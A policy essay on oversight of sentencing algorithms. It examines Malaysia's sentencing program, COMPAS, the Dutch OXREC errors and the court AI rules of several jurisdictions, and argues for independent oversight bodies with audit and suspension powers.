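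Kansas has been stricter about disclosure. A trial court used an assessment that classed John Walls as high-risk and high-needs to set his probation conditions, but refused to let him see it. He claimed a right to check the questions, answers and scoring. In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated his sentence and sent the case back. Loomis, who lost his case, had seen his answers but not the weights behind his scores. The two state decisions do not settle the law elsewhere, but they suggest that a defendant is more likely to get the facts a tool used than the formula it applied to them.

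### Secrecy, complexity and silence

A program can be a "black box" to a defendant for three reasons. The company may refuse to disclose how it works, it may be too complicated for anyone to explain, or the judge may not say what part its output played in the sentence. Each problem needs a different remedy, but people often use the term without saying which one they mean.

Trade secrecy was the main obstacle in Loomis's case. The two sides could not even agree on how COMPAS used sex. The state said that it compared each offender with others of the same sex, while Loomis believed it might treat being male as a cause of crime. Northpointe could have settled the matter, but the court ruled without knowing. Katyal (2026) sees a wider pattern. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2019, argues that courts too often deny defendants access to the source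 code of software used to convict them. A court can order disclosure, if necessary only to an expert who promises to keep the details confidential. Moore and colleagues would have governments require transparency earlier, when they buy the program.

Disclosure helps only if someone can follow what the company discloses, which depends on the type of program. Lim (2021) explains in *Judicial Decision-Making and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a person can trace the series of classifications in a simple decision tree, while a complex neural network combines many factors in ways that are very hard to picture. When a program is too complex to follow, Cynthia Rudin's remedy is to use a simpler one that works about as well. In her opinion in Loomis's case, Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) performed as well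 as COMPAS.

Malaysia's program may also be fairly simple. Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, had to infer its likely components from what the magistrate disclosed in Denis's case. They discuss two standard methods: linear regression, which can estimate a number such as months in prison, and logistic regression, which can estimate a probability such as the 54% reported in that case. If the program uses either, its developers could print all its weights on a page or two, so the obstacle to examining it would be confidentiality rather than complexity.

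A defendant may be unable to challenge a sentence if the judge gives no reasons, even when the program is simple and public. If a magistrate imposes the recommended ten months without explanation, the defendant cannot tell whether the magistrate adopted the figure or would have chosen it anyway. Written reasons would remedy this, though imperfectly. The defendant may not even know that the court used a program. Moore and colleagues want courts to tell every party when an AI result contributes to a decision, as the magistrate did at the first Malaysian hearing.

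### What a usable explanation would contain

Moore and colleagues think that publishing a program's source code, which defendants often demand, is neither necessary nor sufficient. The code of a regression program might show only that it multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results, while the weights come from the data. They think a defendant needs a clear account of what data the program used, where the data came from and how the program turned it into a recommendation.

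For a recommendation of ten months, this could fit on one sheet. The figures in this example are invented.

| Part of the explanation | What the sheet could show |
|---|---|
| Facts entered | Methamphetamine, 0.05 g; age 34; unemployed; one previous conviction |
| Comparable cases | 40 sentences from 2014–2019, with case numbers |
| Spread of past sentences | Middle half 6–12 months; lowest a fine; highest 24 months |
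| What moved the figure | Starting figure 7 months; previous conviction +2.5; unemployment +0.8; low weight of drug −0.3 |
| What the program left out | Guilty plea, addiction, reason for having the drug |
| Usual error | Within 2 months of the actual sentence in half of test cases |

With this sheet, the defence can make specific arguments. If the previous conviction belongs to someone else, removing it cuts the recommendation to 7.5 months. If it is his, the defendant's lawyer can still argue that unemployment should not add most of a month. The lawyer can also read the 40 cases and show that the longer sentences went to people with worse records. A quarter of comparable offenders got six months or less, which makes the ten-month figure seem less precise and imposing than it would by itself.

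The amounts in the fourth row add up exactly because the example uses linear regression. In a more complex program, the effect of one fact may depend on the others. The court could then rerun the case with one entry changed at a time and print the differences in the result, even if the developer could not describe every step between the entries and the result.

The sheet would explain the recommendation without justifying it. It would show that unemployment added 0.8 months, but the magistrate would have to decide whether unemployment should add anything. Lim argues that a legal decision gets its legitimacy from its reasoning, so nobody can defend a result if its reasoning cannot be set out. The magistrate would therefore still have to say why ten months was right for this man. The defence also needs the sheet before sentencing, while there is still time to change the result.

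### Does Malaysian law allow the program?

Hamid Ismail objected to the program because the Criminal Procedure Code does not mention AI, and he also relied on Articles 5(1) and 8(1) of the Federal Constitution, as Ker reported in *Artificial intelligence is helping courts in Sabah decide jail time* (2020). Article 5(1) forbids depriving anyone of life or liberty "save in accordance with law", and Article 8(1) guarantees equality before the law and equal protection.

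The argument from liberty is that a prison term is not "in accordance with law" if the court reached it partly through a procedure that no law provides for. One reply is that the Dangerous Drugs Act authorises the punishment and the magistrate still imposes it. Daniel Annamalai, a criminal lawyer, told The Vibes that courts using AI must still follow the sections of the Code that govern sentencing. Magistrates also consult textbooks and lists of earlier sentences without a statute naming each one. The defence can read those sources, though, unlike the cases behind the program's figure. Hamid's complaint about outside material is therefore stronger than his complaint that the Code does not mention AI.

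Equality arguments can support either side. The program was meant to make sentencing consistent, but its inputs include nationality and occupation, and a defendant could argue that recommending a longer sentence based on either denies him equal protection. To prove it, he would need to know how much weight the program gives them.

No reported decision settles the objection. According to Ker, Hamid was expected to take the constitutional argument to the High Court. David Wong, then Chief Judge, declined to give a view, saying nobody would know whether the program was constitutional until someone tested it in court. The High Court later shortened Denis's sentence without explanation, so it is unclear whether the constitutional argument had any influence. Sukerdi bin Damit's 2025 appeal concerned the length of his sentence. The Blavatnik School of Government lists both articles as possibly relevant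 to AI but reports no ruling on either as of July 2026.

A recent case on caning gives some idea of how judges might approach the question. In April 2026, the Federal Court held by two to one that caning does not violate the guarantees of liberty and equality (The Vibes, *Apex Court affirms legality of caning, declaring punishment consistent with constitutional guarantees*, 2026). The majority stressed Parliament's authority to set criminal penalties, which suggests that the court is reluctant to overturn a punishment Parliament has chosen. The ruling gives less support to the sentencing program, which court officials introduced and Parliament has not legislated for.

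A statute would also give defendants a definite standard to enforce. Iowa law refers to a "validated risk assessment", and in *State of Iowa v. Demetrias Alan Martin* a man convicted of robbery argued that the state's tool did not qualify. Malaysian defendants have no similar standard they can use to challenge the program.

### Judge, court administration and developer

The magistrate passes the sentence and is legally responsible for it. Malaysia has no rules on AI in criminal proceedings, but a 2019 code of ethics requires magistrates to be independent and diligent. The Blavatnik School of Government suggests that these duties could require magistrates to form their own view of a case and check an AI output before relying on it. It is reasonable to hold a magistrate responsible for accepting an AI's figure too readily, but much less reasonable to blame them for a weight in the model that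 nobody in the courtroom could have seen.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | Can the defendant show it? |
|---|---|---|
| The form listed another man's conviction | Whoever filled in or checked the form | Yes, if he can see the entries |
| The form had no place for his addiction | The court administration, which approved the form | Yes, by telling the magistrate |
| The program added time for unemployment | The developer and the court administration | Only with the weights or a series of test runs |
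| The magistrate accepted the figure without thinking | The magistrate | Only if the reasons reveal it |

The court administration chooses the program, decides which offences to use it for and can stop using it, but it is easy to overlook because it does not appear at the hearing. In Wisconsin, the Department of Corrections chose COMPAS as the statewide tool in 2012, and four years later nobody had completed a study of its accuracy there. The Wisconsin Supreme Court said that places using such tools must be able to maintain them and monitor their accuracy. It still upheld Loomis's sentence, so the officials who should have arranged the study faced no consequences for failing to do so.

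The developer usually answers to the court administration under a contract, not to the defendant. A contract could require the developer to disclose the weights and correct errors. Without such terms, the developer can say the judge made the decision, while the judge can say the program's workings were confidential. An appeal can shorten the sentence but does not oblige the developer or the court administration to change the program.

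### Is an ordinary appeal enough?

One could argue that software needs no extra safeguards, because appeal courts already correct sentences based on faulty reports and mistaken facts. On this view, a poor recommendation did no harm if ten months is right for the offence, and if it is too long, the appeal court can shorten it without knowing anything about algorithms. Denis's case supports this view, since he got a shorter sentence although no court publicly examined the program. In its brief, Wisconsin adds that rules improve when several courts consider a new question before the highest court settles it.

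An appeal can help only those who bring one, and no figures appear to be public on how many people sentenced with the program's help have appealed. Two of the three reported drug cases reached the High Court, but this is weak evidence of the usual rate, because appealed cases are more likely to be reported. There are good reasons to expect a low rate. The defendants in those cases had pleaded guilty, and someone serving nine or ten months may finish much of the sentence before a court hears the appeal. A defendant who does not know how the program reached its figure may also see no grounds for appeal.

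Defendants who do appeal can lose before a court considers the program. In the three Iowa cases, the defendants' due process arguments failed because their lawyers had not raised them at sentencing, which is hard to do without knowing how the tool works. Wisconsin requires a defendant to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor. Its rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, so Loomis could not have the scores excluded by showing that they would fail the trial test for expert evidence.

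An appeal court also looks for sentences that are clearly wrong, but a faulty program may produce many that are only slightly wrong. If a coding error added one month to the sentences of 1,000 people and 30 of them appealed, the other 970 would serve the extra month even if every appeal succeeded. Most of the 30 would probably lose because, for example, a court that would have accepted ten months would not see eleven as excessive.

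## Why argue for an oversight body as well as a judge?

A judge can reject a poor recommendation in the case at hand, and an appeal court can shorten a sentence. Neither can do much about a small error that affects a thousand people. The argument for giving an independent body authority over the whole program has four steps:

- Some faults show up only when someone compares many cases.
- No single judge or appeal court sees enough cases to notice them.
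- The developer and the court administration that bought the program have reasons not to look.
- Someone independent of both must therefore look, and must be able to act on what they find.

### How many cases it takes to see a fault

Suppose a program leads courts to imprison one group of defendants a month longer than another for the same conduct. Sentences also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 4 months among comparable cases. Anyone who compares the two averages has to tell a one-month gap from chance. The number of cases they need in each group is:

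2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *d*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation and *d* is the size of the gap. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if there is one.

| Gap between the groups | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 63 |
| 1 month | 251 |
| Half a month | 1,004 |
| A third of a month | 2,258 |

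A third of a month is the gap that remained in the earlier employment example after the developers deleted ethnicity.

Detecting a one-month gap takes about 500 cases in all if the groups are the same size, but about 1,400 if one group makes up only a tenth of defendants. A magistrate who sentenced 50 comparable people a year, half from each group, would need ten years to reach 500. In a single year, he would have about a 14% chance of detecting the gap. An appeal court hears cases from many magistrates, but it sees only appealed cases, which are not a fair sample.

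Some faults are much easier to find. A tester who reruns a case with one entry changed can see at once that unemployment adds 25 days. It takes many cases to find out what happens in court, such as which defendants get the extra days, how far judges follow the recommendation, and how often clerks enter the wrong facts. A magistrate could rerun a case between hearings, but finding a fault would not correct it in any other courtroom.

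An auditor who tests 20 characteristics at the 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm even if the program is fair, so it is better to choose the tests in advance and check any finding on new cases.

### A fault that lasted seven years

Dutch probation officers began using OXREC, a risk assessment tool, in 2018. It uses 13 facts about a person, such as age, sex and drug use, to estimate the chance of reoffending within two years. Officers consider the result when they advise prosecutors and courts. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("risky use of algorithms", 2026) reported that the software had contained errors from the start. It swapped the formulas for prisoners and people who were not in prison. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the correct 0.571.

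Every predicted probability was therefore wrong, though sometimes only slightly. The inspectorate simulated all possible combinations of inputs and estimated that the faults had changed the risk category for general reoffending in about 21% of them, making it too low in 14% and too high in 7%. Real defendants are not spread evenly over these combinations, so the true share may be different. The inspectorate did not study how the scores had affected officers' advice or judges' sentences, so it is unknown whether anyone received the wrong sentence.

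The officers also used three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectorate found no software errors in these, but researchers had tested only one on Dutch offenders, using data from 1995 to 2002.

The OXREC case supports an oversight body because the errors lasted when nobody had the job of checking whether the software followed the published formula. The fault wasn't statistically hard to see. The formula was public and fairly simple, so a defence lawyer who had the client's entries could have recalculated the score and found that it didn't match.

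### Reasons not to look

A company that sells a sentencing program may lose the contract if a test finds a serious fault. A court administration that has promised consistent sentences may face embarrassment and many appeals. Both can also blame the person who used the program, as Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He describes the arrest of an innocent Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had relied on it. So did the police chief, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers had investigated badly, but their superiors had chosen to use such an unreliable system.

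In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OXREC could lead to ethnic profiling. Two of its inputs, income and a score for the person's neighbourhood, can act as proxies for a migration background. Despite this warning, the Dutch probation services decided that there was no discrimination and took no steps to measure or prevent it.

But institutions do sometimes look for faults in their own tools. The same services had commissioned a study in 2018, which found that OXREC's estimates were too high for Dutch offenders, and the estimates were then lowered for everyone. Malaysia's developer removed race from its program. The argument needs only the modest claim that developers and courts tend to test before launch, for problems they already have in mind, and have less reason to keep looking once they depend on the program.

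The Dutch case also shows why someone independent needs authority as well as expertise. Van Dijck could study and criticise the published formula, but the services were free to disagree. The inspectorate examined the program's code, design documents and change records, and so found errors that could not be found from the published formula. It told the services' boards in July 2025, and they began repairs.

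Even then, stopping the tool was difficult. The inspectorate thought it logical to suspend OXREC if the services could not fix it quickly, but had not studied the consequences. The services told the inspectorate that suspension would seriously disrupt their work, but they later paused the tool after consulting the prosecution service, the courts and the prison service.

### How a human in the loop can protect a bad program

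Green's main argument is that requiring a person to review each output can help keep a faulty program in use. He examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 laws or bills. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, a rule that officials can satisfy by having someone approve each output without reading it. Another 14 emphasised the reviewer's discretion, and seven required the person's involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word.

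According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot do the job these policies give them. Explanations may even lead people to trust wrong recommendations more. The promise of human review still reassures the public, so officials no longer have to show that the program is good enough to use.

Green finds a contradiction in the Loomis ruling, in which the court praised risk scores as a way to improve sentencing but upheld a sentence that they had supposedly not changed. Scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they may never change one. Green also thinks that the court, which was unwilling to allow COMPAS without a judge, had little evidence for allowing it with one. He argues that if officials expect people to overrule a program often, the officials should improve it or stop using it.

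Green's view of the evidence is more pessimistic than the research on real courts supports, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign so far that judges rely too much on risk tools. His point about reassurance is stronger, and Chen and colleagues' experiment on perceived fairness supports it.

### Green's alternative

Green would make public agencies justify an algorithm before using it in a high-stakes decision, starting by showing that it belongs in the decision. He would ban some uses however accurate the algorithm is. For other uses, whether an algorithm belongs would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

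| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all of the decision | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

An algorithm counts as trustworthy only if it has passed rigorous tests for the task and its code, training data and development are open to inspection. Malaysia's program would probably not qualify, because its model is confidential and no accuracy figures appear to be public. Rape sentencing needs much discretion, so by this standard judges would sentence without the program. Minor drug possession may need less discretion, but courts could use the program only if research showed that it improved their sentences.

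The agency would also need evidence that people use the algorithm well. Researchers would first run experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use it. The agency would plan how to monitor the algorithm's use, for example by checking whether officials overrule it more often for one racial group. It would then publish its case and seek approval from the public or an elected body. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018, and Green suggests the same procedure for algorithms. State and federal agencies could publish their plans and answer public comments.

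This would have exposed many weaknesses in Malaysia's program before any magistrate used it. But public approval is riskier for sentencing than for surveillance cameras. *The impact of algorithms on legitimacy in sentencing* (Tiarks, 2021) cites a survey in which 70% of people in England and Wales thought sentences were too lenient. Voters who felt that way might support a program because it was harsh.

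Green also leaves monitoring after launch largely to the agency, so his proposal supports a check before use more clearly than a standing body. A reviewer who read a written justification for OXREC, however, would have seen the correct formula and had no reason to suspect the software. The case for a standing body depends mainly on what can go wrong after launch, when developers change the software, Parliament changes the law, or judges start using the recommendations differently.

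### Who has asked for an oversight body?

Temitope Lawal and Marion Oswald, of Northumbria University, have asked for independent oversight of AI in the Crown Courts of England and Wales. In a submission to Brian Leveson's review of the criminal courts, they suggested bodies such as data ethics committees with members from varied backgrounds. The committees would check AI tools for problems with scientific validity and advise on whether and how to use them. The submission does not propose giving the committees power to stop a tool from being used.

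A police trial of a transcription tool also supports looking beyond a single office. The tool produced witness statements faster, but its errors and the corrections left prosecutors with more material to review. If the police had measured only their own time, they would have judged the trial a success.

Others have proposed rules or oversight by judges. The framework that McClory-Tiarks and colleagues propose for probation would require an assessment before anyone adopts an AI tool and include a procedure for withdrawing tools that cause harm. It provides more power to stop a tool than an advisory committee would have, but it is not a separate body. In *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing Practices*, Niriella (2025) recommends regulation, transparency and judicial oversight for sentencing in Sri Lanka. A law reform institute has urged Ontario to adopt a broad framework for AI in criminal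 justice, according to Law360 Canada's *Ontario urged to regulate AI use in criminal justice sector*.

FedScoop's *US courts would study AI speech-to-text under bipartisan, bicameral bill* describes a bill in the US Congress that would create a task force to study speech recognition, and no other use of AI, in the federal courts. The task force would have 18 months to make recommendations. Its 15 members would include judges, prosecutors and clerks, along with civil liberties specialists and others from outside the federal government. The National Court Reporters Association, whose members do the work that this software would replace, supports the bill.

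None of these proposals includes a permanent, independent body with power to suspend a sentencing program. The full argument therefore goes beyond what the people closest to the subject have generally proposed.

### Ministers or judges?

If ministers controlled the oversight body, they could change sentences without changing the law. A government that wanted harsher drug sentences could approve a program that usually recommended 12 months and reject one that usually recommended 10. When a member of Parliament asked what the UK government was doing about judges' use of AI, the minister replied that judges "are constitutionally independent" and have their own policies on it (Sackman, 2025, *Courts*).

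This is a good reason to keep the body out of a justice ministry but a poor reason not to have one, because governments can influence sentencing through the software itself. If the state-owned company behind Malaysia's program changed how the program treats previous convictions, magistrates would see different recommendations and might never learn why. An independent body that examined such changes would help protect judges from political pressure.

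The body's records could also threaten judges' independence, because they would show how often each judge departed from the recommendation. Senior judges could use that information against colleagues, as critics fear could happen with China's warnings about unusual sentences. The body does not need judges' names to audit a program, so courts could replace the names with codes.

Judges could run the body themselves, since they understand sentencing and are independent of ministers. In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales set out its approach in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The judiciary promises strict safeguards and robust testing, and the statement guides senior judges in their work with the court service and the Ministry of Justice on adopting AI.

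But judges would then be checking tools their own leaders had chosen. A committee of judges who worked under David Wong would have found it hard to tell him to switch off the Malaysian program. Members from outside the judiciary would make this easier, especially if different institutions appointed them for fixed terms. Statisticians, defence lawyers and people who work with victims would also notice different faults.

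### Rubber stamps and costs

An oversight body could approve programs without properly checking them, and its approval would then reassure people for no good reason. Suppose 30% of the programs that courts propose have serious faults. If the body approves every sound program and 80% of the faulty ones, the share with serious faults falls only to about 26% among the programs it approves. But a magistrate who knows that experts have approved a program may trust it more.

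Green's criticism of human review therefore applies to oversight bodies too. To address it, the court administration should have to prove that the program works, and the oversight body should publish its evidence and its refusals. The body should test the software that courts will run, because OXREC would have passed a test of its published formula. Approval should expire after a few years, so that continuing to use an old program requires a new decision.

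Checking would cost money, and small court systems may lack the staff or the cases. A court with 200 comparable cases a year would need two and a half years to collect the 500 needed to detect a one-month gap. Neighbouring jurisdictions could share an oversight body, and test runs with invented defendants cost little.

Errors also do harm. If a program added 25 days to a sentence because the defendant was unemployed, and magistrates followed it in 1,000 such cases a year, the defendants would together spend about 68 extra years in prison for every year the program ran. If a government could not afford to check the program, its courts could return to a searchable database of past sentences, which needs less checking because it does not recommend sentences.

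### Existing institutions, or a ban?

Some places already have an institution, such as Virginia's sentencing commission, that could do much of this work. Its weakness is that it designed the tools it reports on. A commission could take on oversight if the people who audited a tool were independent of those who built it. Appeal courts are much less suitable because they must wait for someone to appeal.

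A deeper objection is that courts should not use these tools at all. Tiarks argues that algorithms are likely to make sentencing less legitimate by increasing bias and reducing transparency. Sentencing in England and Wales is already opaque, because judges have no set procedure for choosing between the purposes of punishment. In one case she describes, a man with mental illness seriously injured someone with a hammer. The trial judge gave him a three-year community order with treatment, but the Court of Appeal replaced it with five years in prison on the ground that he deserved retribution. A program trained on both kinds of sentence would combine their purposes in a single figure without showing that it had.

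Official advice in England is divided. The second part of Leveson's review warned against predictive tools because they could be biased, and called for AI to support human decisions without replacing them, according to Legal Cheek's *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge* (2026). The Independent Sentencing Review suggested in 2025 that AI could help assess who was suitable for a community sentence, as McClory-Tiarks and colleagues note.

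Green opposes banning all government algorithms, but he warns that even effective human review could make an unjust one harder to remove. An oversight body could create the same problem if it spent years refining a program that courts should never have adopted. The body must therefore be free to decide that no version of a program is acceptable for sentencing some offences, such as rape. A ban would also need someone to enforce it, since judges can open a general language model on their own computers. Supporters of a ban therefore also have reason to want a body that can find out what courts are using.

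### The powers such a body needs

The argument and the objections to it lead to six requirements.

| Requirement | What it involves | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Reading the code, running test cases, and comparing what courts entered, what the program recommended and what judges imposed | A swapped formula or a one-month gap goes unnoticed |
| Approval before use | Refusing a program, if necessary for good, and testing it again after major changes | Courts come to depend on the program before anyone has tested it |
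| Power to suspend | Stopping the program for one offence, in one region or everywhere | Courts keep using a program with a known fault |
| Publication | Releasing tests, refusals and reasons without needing permission | Nobody can tell careful approval from a rubber stamp |
| Complaints | Hearing from defendants, victims, lawyers and judges | The body misses problems that the records don't show, such as a form with no place for addiction |
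| Outside members | Including people who do not work for the courts, the government or the developer | Members have to judge a program that their superiors chose |

Access to data matters most, because without it the body would have little basis for using its other powers. The power to suspend a program is the hardest to use once courts rely on the program, so the body should refuse approval unless the court administration has shown how magistrates would manage without it.

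The oversight body does not need power over individual sentences, and giving it any would threaten judicial independence. If it found that an error had added a month to 1,000 sentences, it should tell the people affected, most of whom would never have appealed. The courts would then decide whether to shorten each sentence. They would have to act quickly, because some people would already be serving the extra month.

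## Which oversight bodies and rules exist, and what can they do?

No country appears to have given an independent body all of these powers over a sentencing program. India's Supreme Court has drafted regulations that would create most of them, and the Philippine Supreme Court must already authorise every AI tool that courts there use. A European Union law grants strong powers over court software, but the relevant parts will not apply until December 2027. Malaysia's courts have used their program since 2020, but the country still has no rules written for it.

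### Court rules in force

The strictest rule applies in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 2026 its High Court adopted a policy that bans AI from "bail/sentencing considerations" and every other part of deciding a case, according to The Indian Express' *Gujarat High Court issues AI policy; bans use in decision-making*. Anyone who breaks the policy faces disciplinary proceedings. A magistrate in Gujarat could not use a program like Malaysia's even for a second opinion. But the policy lets judges use AI to find precedents, so a magistrate could ask for earlier sentences in similar drug cases. If most of them were ten months, the list could pull him towards that figure much as a program's recommendation would.

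The Philippine Supreme Court allows courts to use AI in sentencing, but only with tools that the full Supreme Court has authorised. It adopted this framework on 18 February 2026, and a circular put it into effect on 11 March, according to Olegario's *Supreme Court Sets Governance Framework for Responsible Use of Human-Centered Augmented Intelligence*. Daily Guardian's *PHL Supreme Court adopts AI rules* adds that a risk assessment must come first, that new tools start with a pilot, and that monitoring and audits continue afterwards.

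The framework also creates a permanent committee whose members will come from the legal profession and other relevant fields, including technology ethics. Manila Bulletin's *SC adopts framework on AI use in judiciary* (2026) calls it the main advisory body. The committee will guide the design, purchase and evaluation of AI tools, according to Austral, a lawyer who summarised the framework for the Bohol Tribune. It can advise against a tool, but the justices decide whether to approve it. Because the justices also sit on the country's highest court of appeal, a defendant who argued there that an approved program was faulty would be asking them to criticise their own decision.

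Under the Philippine Supreme Court's AI governance framework, judges and court staff must disclose any use of AI in plain language and record how much the AI contributed. Inquirer's *SC* quotes a rule that a user is "personally responsible for the output the tool produces and its consequences". This is harsh for a judge who uses a sentencing program with confidential weights. The framework also bars courts from basing a decision solely on AI output, according to MLex's *Philippine Supreme Court adopts AI governance framework for judiciary* (2026). Green's criticism of rules against decisions made "solely" by software applies to this ban too.

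Pakistan's *National Guidelines for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Institutions of Pakistan* create no body to approve or check software. The National Judicial (Policy Making) Committee issued them on 29 April 2026 (Geo News, 2026), and they came into force at once. A judge who uses AI must record independent reasoning. Users must also be able to identify the AI-generated parts of a document and explain how they verified them. The paragraph headed "Accountability and Oversight" requires only training. The permitted uses include predicting how long cases will take, but the guidelines do not mention sentencing, and the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI integration in Pakistan's criminal justice system* notes that they do not deal with criminal justice specifically.

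China's Supreme People's Court set national policy in an opinion issued in December 2022. AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances. Judges may use its output only as a reference and may stop using a tool at any time. The opinion suggests that ethics committees review such tools but does not detail the committees' powers. It also supports software that warns when a judgment deviates from similar ones. If a judge ignores one program's recommendation, as the opinion allows, another may therefore flag the sentence.

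### India's draft regulations

The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) contain the most detailed plan for overseeing court software. The court's AI committee published them for comment on 3 June 2026, and the Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) gave people longer to respond. They were still a draft on 28 November, when the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's report *'उबाऊ काम करे मशीन'* covered a speech about them by D. Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India. A final version would take effect in each High Court's area only when that court's chief justice set a date.

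The draft bars AI systems from sentencing without a human in the loop. The system's output is advisory, and a judge must evaluate the question independently. The draft does not require the judge to choose a sentence before seeing the recommendation, so it does little to stop the recommendation from anchoring the judge's decision.

Malaysia's program would probably fail some of the other conditions. Sentencing is not on the draft's list of ordinary uses, so a court would need specific written approval. The draft also bans undisclosed or unexplainable AI wherever it may materially affect a person's liberty. A system counts as explainable only if its factors and weights can be explained in terms a litigant can understand without technical knowledge, but the details of Malaysia's model are confidential.

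Another provision forbids using AI for "dispute-outcome prediction". Malaysia's program may have done this when it gave a nine-month sentence a probability of 52.56%. The drafters may have had civil lawsuits in mind, but the phrase could be read as banning the kind of program that the sentencing rule permits under conditions. The final version needs to make clear whether the ban covers sentencing programs.

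The draft is much stricter about risk scores than about recommended sentences, although a recommendation in months probably affects the sentence more directly. It bans any use of AI to score a person's chance of reoffending or missing court, and no authority may relax the ban. COMPAS would probably be illegal, but a checklist like Virginia's might not be, because the ban covers only AI systems and a clerk can add up the points by hand.

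Bodies at two levels would enforce these rules. A permanent Apex Body at the Supreme Court would set national standards. Six of its members would be judges, and the others would include an official from the electronics and information technology ministry, experts in finance and cybersecurity, at least one advocate who knows technology law, and a professor of AI from the National Judicial Academy. The Chief Justice of India would choose most members. The draft reserves no seat for a criminal defence lawyer, a statistician or anyone who works with victims.

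Each High Court would also have an AI Committee of at least three judges and a senior member of its technical secretariat. The committee would approve tools for its own area after an assessment of their training data, bias and likely errors. It could order a trial in which the tool's output had no effect on real cases. Private developers would have to agree by contract to let the secretariat inspect the system and its data, so that they could not use commercial secrecy to block an audit.

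The committee could suspend a system that broke one of the bans. Under the draft, audit findings would also decide whether courts keep using a system. This rule should cover serious faults that don't break a ban. Every High Court would need a tested plan for working without its AI tools. Such a plan would have made it easier to suspend OXREC.

The weakest part of the plan is the audit. Courts would audit programs "in-house" at least once a year, and could not share code or data with a third party for an audit outside their premises. This protects confidential case files, but it also means that courts would check the programs they use themselves. In his November speech, Chandrachud called for independent audits, a way for parties to challenge errors, and a rule that nobody should lose their liberty because of a probability score.

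The draft also gives the Apex Body a conflict of interest. The body would "regulate and promote" AI, and one of its committees would develop tools to help judges decide cases. Courts would start from a presumption in favour of responsible adoption, and anyone who refused or restricted a tool would have to give written reasons. A member who thought no program should recommend sentences for rape could still argue for refusal, but would have to overcome that presumption.

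The route for a complaint would depend on what had gone wrong. A party harmed by a banned use of AI could apply to the court where it happened. If a program added 25 days because a man was unemployed, and the judge properly reviewed the recommendation, the man might not qualify to apply, but he could still use an ordinary appeal. The Apex Body could hear wider grievances about AI and recommend action.

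### The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* of 2024 classes software as high-risk if it helps a judicial authority research facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. This includes systems that recommend sentences, but not software that transcribes hearings or schedules cases. The developer of a high-risk system must test it for accuracy, document how it works and use suitable training data.

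The developer must also make human oversight possible by ensuring that the person using the system can understand its limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias. The Act mentions automation bias by name but not anchoring, which a warning about trusting machines would do little to prevent.

No outside body has to approve court software before it launches. The developer checks its own compliance, and the court administration assesses how the software may affect people's rights. The OXREC case suggests the lack of outside approval is a serious gap.

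After launch, oversight passes to a national authority, which for court software must be the data protection authority or another body with similar independence. It can demand the training data and, where necessary, the source code. It can also order corrections or take the system out of use. The Act forbids it to interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity, so it could withdraw a sentencing program but could not shorten anyone's sentence. Anyone may complain to the authority, and a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the court administration to explain the system's role in it.

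The simplest remedy for anchoring is to show the program's figure only after the judge has entered a provisional sentence. A program used this way would probably still be high-risk under the Act if it used the defendant's age, job and record. The Act excludes software from the high-risk class if it only compares a decision already made with past patterns and is not meant to influence that decision without proper human review. But this exception does not cover systems that profile people, and using those details would probably count as profiling.

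These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply to court software from 2 December 2027. A related ban has applied since February 2025. It covers AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime, but it does not cover tools that support a human assessment based on facts linked to criminal activity.

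### Treaties and guidance

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must have an independent way to oversee compliance, with the necessary powers, expertise and money. They must also consider whether to ban or pause some uses of AI. Each country decides what its oversight body may do, so a government could comply without creating one specifically for courts.

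The organisation's commission on the efficiency of justice gave more specific advice in a 2018 ethical charter, which sorted court uses of AI by how much caution they need. The uses needing most caution included profiling people in criminal cases and showing judges a mass of their colleagues' decisions in a way that ties them to the usual result. The second is the main worry about Malaysia's program, which launched more than a year after the charter came out. The commission can only advise governments.

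UNESCO's guidelines for courts, published in December 2025, set out 15 principles for judges and court administrations, including human oversight and the ability to audit a system. They are not binding, and Malaysia had not formally adopted them by July 2026, according to the Blavatnik School of Government.

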